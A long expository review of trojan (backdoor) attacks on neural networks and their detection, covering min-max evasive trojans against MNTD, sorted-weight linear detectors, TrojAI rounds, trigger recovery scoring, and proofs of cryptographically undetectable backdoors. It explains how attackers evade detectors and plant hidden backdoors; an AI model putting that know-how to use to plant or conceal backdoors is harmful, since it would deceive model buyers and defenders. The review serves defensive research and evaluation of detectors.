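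The 2022 experiments seemed to match the theory. On digits, small photographs and satellite images, the detector gave min-max trojans the same probability, 0.5, as clean networks, which Sahabandu and colleagues counted as 100% evasion. But on the photographs the detector had also missed the ordinary trojan, so its failure on the min-max version is little evidence for the theory. Sahabandu and colleagues suspect that training against min-max trojans had made the detector worse at catching ordinary ones. A defender who retrains should therefore keep the old detector.

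The digit trojan was also less accurate on clean images, by enough that a buyer who measured accuracy would have noticed. It scored 95.36%, against 99.12% for the clean network, which is about 376 more errors in a test set of 10,000.

In 2024, Sahabandu and colleagues put MNTD into the game and played 20 rounds. They report its AUROC against ordinary trojans, against min-max trojans when the attacker moved last, and against the same trojans after MNTD had trained on them:

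| Trojans | Ordinary | Attacker last | Detector last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% |
| Digits (MNIST), blended | 100% | 0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Spoken commands, patch | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| Spoken commands, blended | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% |

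If the game had reached the end point in the proof, MNTD would have scored about 50% whichever side moved last. It scored 0% because each attacking turn pushed the trojaned networks' outputs too far towards what the current detector classified as clean, so the trojaned networks scored as cleaner than any clean network.

An AUROC of 0% means that the detector ranked every trojan below every clean model, so reversing its scores would separate the two perfectly. A defender with a few labelled min-max trojans could have kept the previous version of MNTD, reversed its scores, and reached 100% in seven of the eight settings and 96.4% in the other. Retraining did much worse. The outputs still contained nearly all the information needed to catch these trojans, but the retrained MNTD failed to use it. Sahabandu and colleagues instead read the last column as evidence that the attack hurts even a defender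 who knows all about it.

The individual scores are also less precise than they look. Almost every AUROC for MNTD is a multiple of 1/1,024, as it would be in a test with 32 trojaned and 32 clean networks. On a test that small, random guessing would score between about 36% and 64% in 95% of trials. The 62.3% on digit patches is compatible with chance, while the six scores from 75% to 88% are clearly above it. The 27.7% on spoken commands is below that range, which is strange for a detector that trained on the attack.

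MNTD had done worse against the winning entries of the 2022 challenge, staying near 50% even after training on each team's trojans. The best of those entries were harder for a retrained MNTD to detect than most min-max trojans.

The attack again lowered accuracy on the harder tasks, so the evasion and task losses did conflict in practice, at least on those tasks. For networks with a patch trojan, accuracy on clean recordings of spoken commands fell from 83.3% to 74.8%. On CIFAR-100, their clean accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.7%, and their attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 94.1%. On digits, clean accuracy dropped by only 0.1 points.

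### Three detectors outside the game

Sahabandu and colleagues also tried their trojans on three detectors that had played no part in the training:

- Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small trigger.
- TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on implausible triggers, to reduce false alarms.
- STRIP mixes an input with other inputs and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Its designers meant it to catch triggered inputs while a network is in use, but here it had to judge whole networks.

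The detectors' scores fell in every setting. On digit patches, Neural Cleanse went from 87.5% to 55.9%, TABOR from 83.1% to 57.0%, and STRIP from 83.8% to 36.7%. Sahabandu and colleagues conclude that the attack's success is "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism".

The comparison can't support that conclusion because the type of attack changed along with the training method. The ordinary trojans had a single target label. For the min-max trojans in this test, Sahabandu and colleagues switched to an all-to-all attack because these detectors weren't designed to catch it. Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for a single target label, which such an attack doesn't have. STRIP has a similar problem because the label of a triggered image now depends on what the image shows, so mixing in another image changes the prediction as it would in a clean network.

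The switch from single-target to all-to-all trojans could account for Neural Cleanse's whole drop on digits. Xu and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse scored 51.5% on all-to-all digit trojans with no evasive training, slightly lower than its score on the min-max version. Separating the effect of the switch from that of evasive training would require testing ordinary all-to-all trojans and single-target min-max trojans on the same detectors.

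Even with both changes, the evasion was incomplete. Neural Cleanse and TABOR still scored about 67% on spoken commands with a blended trigger. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Neural Cleanse's accuracy could not fall much further because it was already low on the ordinary trojans, between 57% and 63%. A 2024 conference poster by Sahabandu and colleagues, which describes its results as preliminary, reports that the attack reduces four detectors' AUROC to 0 on the image tasks. But the full results show scores near 0 only for MNTD, the detector inside the game.

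### Putting the weights in order

The min-max game never tests a detector that reads weights. The simplest such detector is the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues, which learns one coefficient for each weight it uses. Because a network can have millions of weights, Huster and colleagues score each weight by how well it alone separates clean example networks from trojaned ones, and keep the best 1,000.

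Such a detector needs examples because it is hard to predict from first principles where in the weights a trojan will leave its mark, even when the mark is clear. In one collection of image classifiers, the overall size of the weights was useless for telling trojaned networks from clean ones, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that learned from the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The linear classifier on individual weights reached an AUROC of 99% on the same kind of network.

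It is hard to train a detector on individual weights when the networks started from different random weights. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the network computes, so training is equally likely to produce any order, and a layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders.

A layer in a clean network might have three weights of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, in random order, and a trojan might raise the largest to 1.4. The raised weight is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, so each position gives a linear classifier only a weak, noisy signal. Sorting the weights from smallest to largest puts the raised one last in every trojaned network. The classifier can then detect the trojan by checking whether the last value is above about 1.15.

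Huster and colleagues sort each tensor, the array that holds one layer's weights or biases. Position 1,000 in a sorted tensor always holds the thousandth-smallest value, whatever order the neurons came in. Sorting removes the information about which weight belongs to which neuron but keeps every value, so it preserves far more detail than a mean and a standard deviation.

Without sorting, picking the best 1,000 weights can also make the classifier worse. If 100,000 weights contained no information, the best of them would still reach an AUROC of around 67% on 225 example networks by chance. The classifier would then base its rule on patterns that don't recur in new networks.

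The effect on the 2022 challenge data was large:

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, MNIST | Random | 54% | 87% |
| Challenge, CIFAR-10 | Random | 71% | 100% |
| Challenge, CIFAR-100 | Random | 100% | 100% |
| Challenge, GTSRB | Random | 44% | 90% |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Shared model | 96% | 94% |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Shared model | 100% | 80% |
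| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Shared model | 98% | 81% |

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on trojan detection, released its test networks in numbered rounds. The round 11 networks all began as copies of the same few pre-trained models. Their neurons mostly stayed in the same positions during fine-tuning, so the weights already lined up between copies of the same model, and sorting only destroyed information.

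The perfect unsorted score on CIFAR-100 doesn't fit this explanation, and Huster and colleagues don't account for it. Most of a tensor's weights may have shifted in the same direction, which a linear classifier can detect whether or not the weights are sorted. The second stage of training that the organisers' trojans went through could cause such a shift even without a trojan, so these scores are open to the same doubt as the contest's.

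The challenge trojans in the table are the evasive ones from Mazeika and colleagues. Huster and colleagues had 250 labelled networks per dataset. They trained their detector on 90% of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with other splits. So a very simple detector can catch evasive trojans well when it trains on a couple of hundred labelled networks made in exactly the same way. About 50 were generally enough, but in a TrojAI round that supplied only about 23 networks per classifier, many classifiers performed poorly.

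### New networks, new triggers, new data

A test on "unseen" networks may use new kinds of attack, or only new examples of the kinds the detector trained on. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies logistic regression to LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. It trains the detector on 100 poisoned adapters and tests it on 50 others, but both groups come from the same two families of attack and the same range of poisoning rates.

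In a harder test, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Some had a checkerboard trigger, which changes few pixels, and others had a watermark, which changes many pixels slightly. The classifier trained on trojans with one trigger and had to detect trojans with the other.

With sorting, the classifier's AUROC was 97% and 99% on convolutional networks, depending on which trigger it learned from, and 83% and 100% on simpler fully connected ones. Without sorting, it ranged from 45% to 63%. So what the classifier learned wasn't specific to one trigger. But the same people had trained both groups of networks with the same procedure, and none of these trojans was trained to evade detection.

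The method failed on TrojAI's round 13, where the networks do object detection, drawing a labelled box around each object in an image. According to NIST's page for the round, *object-detection-feb2023*, some networks were trained on artificial traffic signs pasted into street scenes and others on aerial photographs. The triggers could change a box's label, delete a box, move it or add a new one. Huster and colleagues write that the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers.

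Their main version scored 52% on round 13, and six variants scored between 51% and 56%. A shortage of examples can't fully explain these low scores. Rounds 13 and 15 both supplied about 40 training networks per architecture, yet the same method scored 97% on round 15, a question-answering round.

The detector also made confident errors. Its cross-entropy on round 13 was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 a defender would have got by assigning every network a 50% chance of having a trojan. A defender relying on the detector's probabilities would have had no warning that they were so unreliable.

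The best rival method used a form of trigger inversion and scored 93% on the same round. That is a good reason to keep searching for triggers, even though Neural Cleanse and ABS did badly in the challenge. A trigger search examines the network being tested, so it depends less on whether that network resembles the defender's examples.

Meta-classifiers that use outputs face the same problem when the data changes. *ArcGen* (2025) describes one trained on ten classes of photographs that the networks under test had never learned. Under that mismatch, its AUROC was up to 14% higher than MNTD's. But the trojans were ordinary patch and blended trojans, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would hold against trojans designed to evade detection.

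### Did TrojAI's detectors learn trojans or rounds?

TrojAI's evaluators worried that teams were building detectors for a particular round instead of for trojans in general. Reese and colleagues distinguish this over-specialisation from overfitting. An over-specialised detector handles new networks from its own round but not networks from other rounds, while an overfitted detector has memorised its training networks and does worse on new ones even from the same round.

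To check for over-specialisation, the evaluators ran every detector from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the networks from all three. Detectors from the first round generalised only slightly, at best, to the later two. Several from the second round also worked on the first, but none worked well on the third. By the third round, one group, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, had detectors that did well on the first and third rounds and reasonably on the second.

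Reese and colleagues count this as progress towards general detectors, but the progress is limited because the third-round detectors were tested on *older* rounds, whose networks the teams had already had a chance to study. A defender facing a new attack needs a detector that works on a *later* round, and the results on later rounds were all poor.

The scores may exaggerate the problem. The evaluators used cross-entropy, so a detector could score badly while still ranking the networks correctly, and some detectors may have needed only a new threshold. This doesn't explain the linear classifier's result in Round 13, where an AUROC of 52% means it ranked the networks barely better than chance.

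Detectors did overfit, but teams could reduce it. In the February 2021 round, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first entry did poorly, and its next three did very well on the training networks but badly on new ones. The entry after those did worse on the training networks but better on new ones, and passed the round's target. To check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, the evaluators compared test scores with scores on a separate holdout set. They found no significant advantage on the test set.

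### Where would the examples come from?

The Final Round of the 2022 challenge is the best evidence that a detector can catch an attack without labelled examples of it. But the main change in that round was the method of inserting the trojans, and entrants had already studied the task for months. In round 13, both the distribution of the networks and the triggers changed, and the linear classifier's performance fell to chance.

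Some weight-based detectors need no examples. A team at the University of California, San Diego, based one on the observation that a trojaned network must assign the target label to a much wider range of inputs than any other label. Reese and colleagues explain that this tends to give the target label unusually large positive weights in the network's last layer. The detector adds up the last-layer weights for each label and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values.

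Suppose the sums for nine digits lie between 4.0 and 5.0, and the sum for the 8 is 7.0. The gap is 2.0 and the range is 3.0, so Q is 0.67, well above the usual threshold of about 0.47 for ten values. If an evasive attacker penalises changes to the weights and the sum for the 8 only reaches 5.4, Q falls to 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.29, so the test flags nothing. With a fixed rule like this, the defender doesn't have to collect examples, but the attacker knows exactly which number to keep down.

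Reese and colleagues suggest screening models quickly by their weights, then confirming the suspicious cases with trigger inversion. Inversion would also give the defender a recovered trigger as evidence, which a weight-based score can't provide. But an evasive trojan that passes the screening would never reach trigger inversion, so a careful defender would have to run inversion, which is slower, on every model.

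The remaining option is for the defender to make the examples, as MNTD does with its shadow networks. The defender then has to guess how the attacker trained the trojan, and a classifier like that of Huster and colleagues needs about 50 networks with the same architecture as the suspect one. Training that many digit classifiers is easy, but a buyer who downloads a large network because training one costs too much can't afford to train 50.

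## Do evasive trojans also hide their target label and trigger?

The owner of a flagged digit classifier knows that it probably contains a trojan, but not its target label (say, 8) or its trigger (say, a square in the corner). Discarding the network is often sensible. But an owner who can't easily replace it, or who wants to know what the attacker was after, needs to know both the label and the trigger.

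An owner who knows only the target label can have a person check every input the network classifies as 8 and accept the other nine digits as before. The label may also reveal the attacker's motive. In a face recognition system, for example, the label is the person the attacker wants to pass as. An owner who knows the trigger can search stored images for earlier attacks, block new ones, and repair the network by retraining it on stamped images with their correct labels. Wang and colleagues likewise intended Neural Cleanse to find out whether a network has a trigger, work out what it looks like, and then remove it.

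Trigger inversion can estimate both the target label and the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask for every label. It takes the label with the smallest mask as its estimate of the target, and the mask and pattern found for that label as its estimate of the trigger. Weight-based methods can sometimes find the target label without reconstructing the trigger. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) looks for a label that is an outlier in the last layer, needs no images, and reports 100% detection on commonly used datasets. It tested more than 700 networks with six types of trigger, but none of its trojans were trained with the evasion loss that Mazeika, Zou and colleagues introduced later.

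### Scoring a recovered trigger

A guess at the target label is right or wrong. A guess at the trigger's location can be partly right, so researchers score it by intersection over union (IoU). For a real mask *A* and a recovered mask *B*,

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number of pixels in at least one of them.

Suppose the real trigger is a 5×5 square, and the recovered mask is the same size but sits two pixels too far left and one pixel too high. The squares share 3 × 4 = 12 pixels and together cover 25 + 25 − 12 = 38, so the IoU is 12/38, or about 32%. Most people would call that a good guess, since it shows where to look. A mask covering all 784 pixels of the digit image scores 25/784, or 3.2%, and doesn't help locate the trigger.

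IoU also doesn't measure whether a recovered pattern works. A patch in the opposite corner might also turn every digit into an 8. A method that found this patch would score an IoU of 0%, even though it had found a real weakness that the owner could use in a repair.

### Neural Cleanse lost the label

Mazeika, Zou and colleagues compared how well detectors recovered target labels and triggers from standard and evasive trojans. According to the reading notes *论文阅读笔记*, Neural Cleanse identified the target label almost perfectly for standard trojans but almost at random for evasive ones. This was unexpected, according to the notes, because the attack was not designed to prevent recovery.

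Neural Cleanse can identify the target label of a trojan that it doesn't detect, so near-random guessing is a worse failure than missed detection alone. Suppose the search for the 8 returns a mask size of 89, and the other nine digits have the invented sizes used earlier, which ran from 90 to 110. The anomaly index is 10 / 5.19, or about 1.9, so the outlier test flags nothing. But 89 is the smallest of the ten sizes, so the guess at the label is correct. The guesses become random only if the target label's mask is no smaller than the others on average.

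The specificity term in the evasion loss is the most plausible cause, because it leaves far fewer patterns that activate the trojan. A search that proceeds by small improvements may never get close to one, and it then has to draw something that looks like an 8, as it would on a clean network. Distribution matching may also contribute by keeping the network's outputs on other images close to those of a clean network, which removes information that could guide the search. Training one set of trojans without the specificity term and another without distribution matching would show which matters more.

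According to the notes, the trigger-mask IoU for Neural Cleanse and ABS was very close to what it had been on standard trojans, but it fell for MNTD and the parameter-statistics detector. The last two learn from examples how a network's outputs or weights vary with the trigger's position. A loss that pulls the outputs and weights towards those of a clean network leaves these detectors less to learn from.

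Oddly, Neural Cleanse was worse at identifying the target labels of evasive trojans than those of standard ones, but located their triggers about as well. Perhaps it was never good at locating triggers. If a standard trojan responds to a dozen unintended patterns, the search will usually find one of those, giving the right label but the wrong location. The IoU would then already be low for standard trojans, with little room to fall. Neural Cleanse's IoU of only 6.6% in the 2022 challenge fits this explanation, although the challenge included no standard trojans for comparison.

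### The challenge's two recovery tracks

The Trojan Detection Challenge had one track for predicting target labels and another for locating triggers. Each supplied 500 labelled networks for training and 1,000 for the final test, split evenly among the four image datasets. Both tracks used the organisers' own evasive trojans. The challenge's *Tracks* page specifies an even mix of patch and blended triggers for the label track, but only patches for the trigger track, since a blended trigger has no location to find.

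Mazeika and colleagues report these results for the top three teams and the published detectors:

| Method | Target labels correct | IoU of trigger masks |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS | 41.6% | – |
| MNTD | 28.6% | 5.5% |

The organisers left ABS out of the trigger track because its designers built it mainly for detection. The organisers also adapted MNTD by changing its last stage to output a rectangle's coordinates in the trigger track and a label in the other track.

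Guessing would score about 6% on labels. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 labels each, CIFAR-100 has 100 and the traffic signs have 43, so the expected accuracy is

(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/43) / 4 ≈ 5.8%.

All three published detectors scored far above that. Neural Cleanse's 55.7% is more than nine times chance, which is hard to reconcile with the near-random result in the original study. Tuning improves search methods of this kind, and the two studies may have used different settings. The trojans may have differed too, since the organisers don't mention the randomization loss when describing the contest networks. Mazeika and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the near-random result is best read as applying only to one configuration of Neural Cleanse on one set of trojans.

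MNTD probably scored low because it had too few training networks, rather than because the trojans were evasive. It had about 125 per dataset, which for CIFAR-100 is barely more than one per label. If the organisers drew target labels at random, about 28 of the 100 labels would have had no training example. The contest rules banned teams from training more networks, but a real defender would be free to do so.

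A trigger search runs the same procedure for every label, so it doesn't need an example of each. All three leading teams used this kind of search. PurdueRutgers combined two published methods, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. K-Arm starts with a short search, then uses most of its computation to search the most promising-looking labels thoroughly. PixelBackdoor, introduced by Tao, drops Neural Cleanse's separate mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels.

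With these, PurdueRutgers named 962 of 1,000 target labels correctly, where Neural Cleanse had named 557. So the trojans had made their labels harder to find by trigger inversion, but a better search made up nearly all of the difference. HRI got another 24 networks right, but Mazeika and colleagues mention trigger inversion as only part of HRI's approach, so PurdueRutgers is the clearer case. Most of the winning entries also used different methods for different datasets and architectures, so the owner of a network with another design couldn't assume the same accuracy without similar work.

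### Why the square was harder to find than the 8

Exness predicted the target label correctly 95.5% of the time, but its IoU for the trigger was only 11.1%. This is partly because a digit classifier has ten possible labels, while a 28×28 image has 164,836 possible rectangles for the trigger.

Identifying the target label also tolerates more error than reconstructing the trigger. A search finds the right label if it does better on the target digit, 8, than on the other digits, and half of the real trigger or a distorted copy may be enough for that. When the reconstructed trigger is scored, every missing or extra pixel lowers the IoU.

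Searches for the smallest possible change are especially likely to miss trigger pixels. About half the pixels in a random black-and-white patch are black, and they change nothing in an empty corner of a digit image, where the background is also black. If a search recovers exactly the 12 white pixels of a 5×5 trigger, its IoU is 12/25, or 48%, even though it has found every trigger pixel that changes those images.

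Teams could correct for this because they knew that every trigger was a rectangle, so drawing the smallest rectangle around the recovered pixels would often restore the full square. But a single stray pixel can stretch that rectangle, for example from 5×5 to 15×15, which reduces the IoU to 25/225, or 11%. A team can respond by running the search several times and penalising each new candidate for resembling the earlier ones, which makes it more likely that one of them is the attacker's trigger. The team then has to choose one candidate, because the track allowed only one mask per network.

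HRI's average of 28.4% seems to come from finding most triggers roughly, rather than finding about a quarter exactly and missing the rest, because Mazeika and colleagues write that its masks overlapped the real trigger most of the time. MNTD's masks often missed the trigger altogether. Its 5.5% and Neural Cleanse's 6.6% may be no better than marking the entire image, which would score 6.3% for a 7×7 trigger on a digit.

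Trigger recovery would be poorly defined if the networks had several working triggers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan attack can plant extra triggers by accident, in which case even an excellent method would sometimes return the wrong patch. The specificity loss makes the search harder, but they argue that it also reduces this problem. A network that behaves normally on incorrect triggers has only one correct answer, so an IoU of 0% means the method made a real mistake.

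That argument is stronger for the trigger's position than for its exact outline. Training on random wrong triggers does little to make the network ignore the real square with a row missing. If the network still outputs 8 when it sees only four of the five rows, no one can tell from its behaviour that the fifth row is part of the trigger. Some of the gap between 28.4% and 100% may be impossible to close, though nobody has measured how much.

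The low scores also don't show that evasive training hid the triggers, because the challenge didn't run the same methods on standard trojans. The original study found that two of its detectors located triggers about equally well in evasive and standard trojans. Locating a small patch from the network alone seems to be hard whether or not the attacker tries to hide it.

### Every network was trojaned

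The entrants in both recovery tracks knew that every network contained a trojan. Their task was easier than an owner's because they never had to consider whether a target label existed. A method that always names the most suspicious label will name one for a clean network too. If a detector flags 100 networks and 20 are false alarms, the owner gets 100 labels, including 20 for networks that have no target label.

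A recovered trigger offers some protection against this, since the owner can stamp it on fresh images and count how many change to the suspected label. The trigger track didn't test that step because it required only a mask, not a pattern, and even a perfect mask shows only where the attacker's pixels go. A more useful test for repairs would measure how often the recovered pattern sets off the trojan and how much of the trojan survives retraining on that pattern. Newer inversion methods, such as Mirzaei's DISTIL, could be tested this way.

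The contest's strongest trojans never went through either recovery track. Mazeika and colleagues report only detection scores for the networks made with NJUST's method. Neural Cleanse did worse on those networks than on the organisers' trojans. If that was because the target label's mask stood out less, the label was probably also harder to identify. The perfect detection scores in the Final Round don't show whether it was, because a detector can recognise a trojaned network from its weights without identifying the label. NJUST had no incentive to hide the label, since the evasion track scored only detection.

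## Could a trojan evade every possible detector?

NJUST's trojans fooled MNTD and ABS but failed against the weight-based detectors of the Final Round. Another attacker might evade those too and still fail against a detector that nobody has built yet. To evade every possible detector, an attacker would need to produce trojaned networks with almost the same distribution as clean ones in every respect a detector could measure.

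### How much overlap an attacker needs

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of networks. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all possible sets, between the share of trojaned networks and the share of clean networks that a set contains:

TV = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|,

where *A* runs over all sets of networks, *P* is the distribution of trojaned networks and *Q* that of clean ones. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of clean networks can catch at most 15% of trojaned ones.

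TV also limits the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the share of trojans caught against the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of *x*, the share caught is at most *x* + TV, and never more than 1. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) integrates this limit for detectors of AI-made images, and the result holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most 0.595, and a TV of 0.5 allows at most 0.875. The second limit applies, for example, when half of the trojaned networks are unmistakably trojaned, half of the clean ones are unmistakably clean, and the rest look alike. Given one trojaned and one clean network, a detector has to guess which is which only when both come from the lookalike halves. That happens in a quarter of pairs, and the detector gets half of those wrong, so it ranks 87.5%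 of all pairs correctly.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same formula as the exact AUROC of the best detector, but in most cases the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the two groups differ only by a shift in one normally distributed statistic and the TV is 0.5, the best detector has an AUROC of 83%.

The bound also implies that if a detector has an AUROC of *a*, TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)). Exness's 99.7% in the Final Round therefore means that the TV between NJUST's trojans and the clean networks is at least 0.92, apart from sampling error. The scores near 50% from MNTD and ABS give no information about TV, because another detector may do better.

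Even a small TV may not protect an attacker who distributes many networks. Suppose a supplier plants trojans in all of its networks or in none, and the TV for a single network is 0.1. If the difference is again a shift in one normally distributed statistic, the best AUROC is 57% for one network but 96% when the statistic is averaged over 100 networks.

### Matching some features leaves the others free

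By the data processing inequality, summarising a network can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between clean and trojaned networks. If an attacker makes a summary's distribution identical for both groups, every detector that reads only that summary does no better than chance, but detectors that read anything else are unaffected.

A trojaned network can match clean networks on each feature separately and still be detectable from the features together. Suppose two statistics are each high in half of the clean networks and half of the trojaned ones. In clean networks they are always both high or both low, while in trojaned networks one is always high and the other low. A detector that uses only one statistic is 50% accurate, but one that uses both can classify every network correctly.

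A trojaned model cannot match a clean model's outputs on every image, because a working trojan has to change the output on triggered images. The attacker can match outputs only on images that the defender is likely to try. In the min-max equilibrium of Sahabandu and colleagues, the outputs of trojaned and clean models have identical distributions, but this result covers only detectors that read outputs.

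Matching parameter statistics has the same weakness. A layer with the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 and a layer with the weights −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41 both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that reads only layer means and standard deviations can't tell them apart, but one that sorts the weights can. The randomization loss acts on such summaries, so even if it worked perfectly, it would not protect the trojan from a detector that reads the sorted weights.

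Zheng et al.'s "trojaned twin" result also concerns one set of features. They define a successful attack in terms of a universal trigger intrinsic to the data distribution, and prove that some trojaned network has outputs very close to a clean network's. They also report that their twins resist current detectors and survive adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs.

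Closeness in outputs is a weak requirement if it means closeness on average. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a twin can misclassify every triggered input and still agree with the clean network on 99.9999% of inputs. The requirement also barely constrains the weights, because networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different weights. Even if each twin's weights were close to those of its clean partner, a collection of twins could have moved in a shared direction, as the early evasive trojans of Mazeika, Zou and colleagues did.

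### When a difference exists but nobody can find it

Every digit classifier with a working 5×5 trojan has some 5×5 patch that makes it classify at least 97% of images as the same digit. If only 10% of clean classifiers have such a patch, the total variation distance (TV) between the trojaned and clean distributions is at least 0.9, however carefully the attacker has matched everything else. A patch trojan can therefore evade every possible detector only if clean classifiers have equally effective patches by accident.

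This difference can be hard to use because the defender doesn't know the trigger. A 5×5 patch of black and white pixels has 2²⁵ possible patterns and 576 possible positions on a digit image, or about 19 billion combinations. A determined defender could try them all on a small network. A 10×10 patch has about 10³⁰ patterns, which is too many to try. Trigger inversion searches without trying every pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to find the trigger.

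Cryptographers therefore distinguish two kinds of hiding. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if their TV is close to 0, so that even a detector with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. They are computationally indistinguishable if every *efficient* detector does little better than guessing. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the computational case the TV may be close to 1. The bound on AUROC then does not protect the attacker, who relies instead on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

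### What has been proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind for neural networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended them to deeper networks.

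| Result | Networks covered | Detector's access | Kind of hiding | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only (black-box) | Computational | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights (white-box) | Computational | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard |
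| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights | Computational | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a faint signal in a few unknown coordinates) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All weights | Computational, compared with noised copies | Sparse PCA is hard, plus conditions on the classifier |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | Statistical | None |

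The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered network behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original. This holds even for someone who has the weights, so trigger inversion must fail. But they do not try to hide the signature checker, and a defender who examines the network's structure may well notice it.

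**Random features.** The two white-box results are much stronger. Even with access to all the weights and the training data, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than chance. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers, so a customer could block the attack by supplying those numbers or making the trainer prove that they were random.

However, these networks have a single hidden layer whose random weights never change. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because most networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them. The attack is also easy to copy, because it adds the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the pattern.

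Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the Fourier-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently create stronger adversarial examples than the key's owner can, so the hidden tampering gives the attacker no special power.

They also criticise a 2024 extension by Kalavasis and colleagues, which uses program obfuscation (making code unreadable without changing what it does). That method is far from practical, and its proof holds only if the clean networks contain obfuscated code too.

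### A hidden weakness that clean networks share

Bogdanov and colleagues construct tampered networks that are statistically close to honest ones, including in their weights. The key lets the attacker change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same. This could help someone disguise an input from a recognition system, but the key doesn't produce a target label, so it wouldn't make a classifier label a 3 as an 8.

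Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, which is why the hiding can be statistical. The attacker has only arranged to know where one family of pairs lies. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody else can efficiently find pairs anywhere near as close, assuming certain lattice problems are hard.

The theorem requires whole-number inputs and a first layer of fixed, normally distributed random weights that compresses the input. The later layers must preserve distances to within a limited factor. This effectively rules out a standard digit classifier, because reducing many features to ten class scores discards information. The demonstration used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of features, with a separate linear classifier on top that was about 89% accurate.

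How well the tampering is hidden depends on the first layer's shape. If the layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the total variation distance (TV) is roughly √(*m*/*n*), up to constants and logarithms. It approaches zero only when *n* is much larger than *m*. In the demonstration, *n* was 784 and *m* was 256, so the formula gives 0.57 before accounting for the unknown constants. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact values for real network sizes to future work.

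They also show that a very simple weight-based detector, which sums the squares of the first layer's weights, does nearly as well as any other. For a layer of 256 × 784 weights, the sum averages 200,704 in untampered networks, with a standard deviation of about 634. Tampering lowers the average by about 256. That gives an AUROC of about 61%, so this detector would find a weak trace of tampering in a network the size of the demonstration's.

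Making the key more powerful weakens the guarantee. In small tests by Bogdanov and colleagues, the key was about a billion times better at producing matching outputs than the search algorithms they tried. Keys that powerful fall outside the statistical theorem. They think efficient detectors would still fail to detect such keys, but haven't proved it.

### Hiding among noised copies

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary trojan. It has a trigger and a target label, and it works on pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. It changes only the final fully connected layers. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling a trojaned network from a clean reference network is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

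The weak point of the argument is its clean reference. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues instead use copies of the original classifier with random noise added to the same final layers. They show that the noise rarely changes a prediction if the classifier is confident on nearly all inputs. They argue that a sound detector has to accept these copies as clean, and would therefore have to accept the trojaned networks too.

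That argument matters less to someone downloading a network, who needs a detector with a low false alarm rate on the networks people upload. The theorem doesn't compare the trojans with those networks. A detector that flagged every classifier with added noise would catch the trojans, and its false alarms on noised copies would do no harm if nobody distributed those copies.

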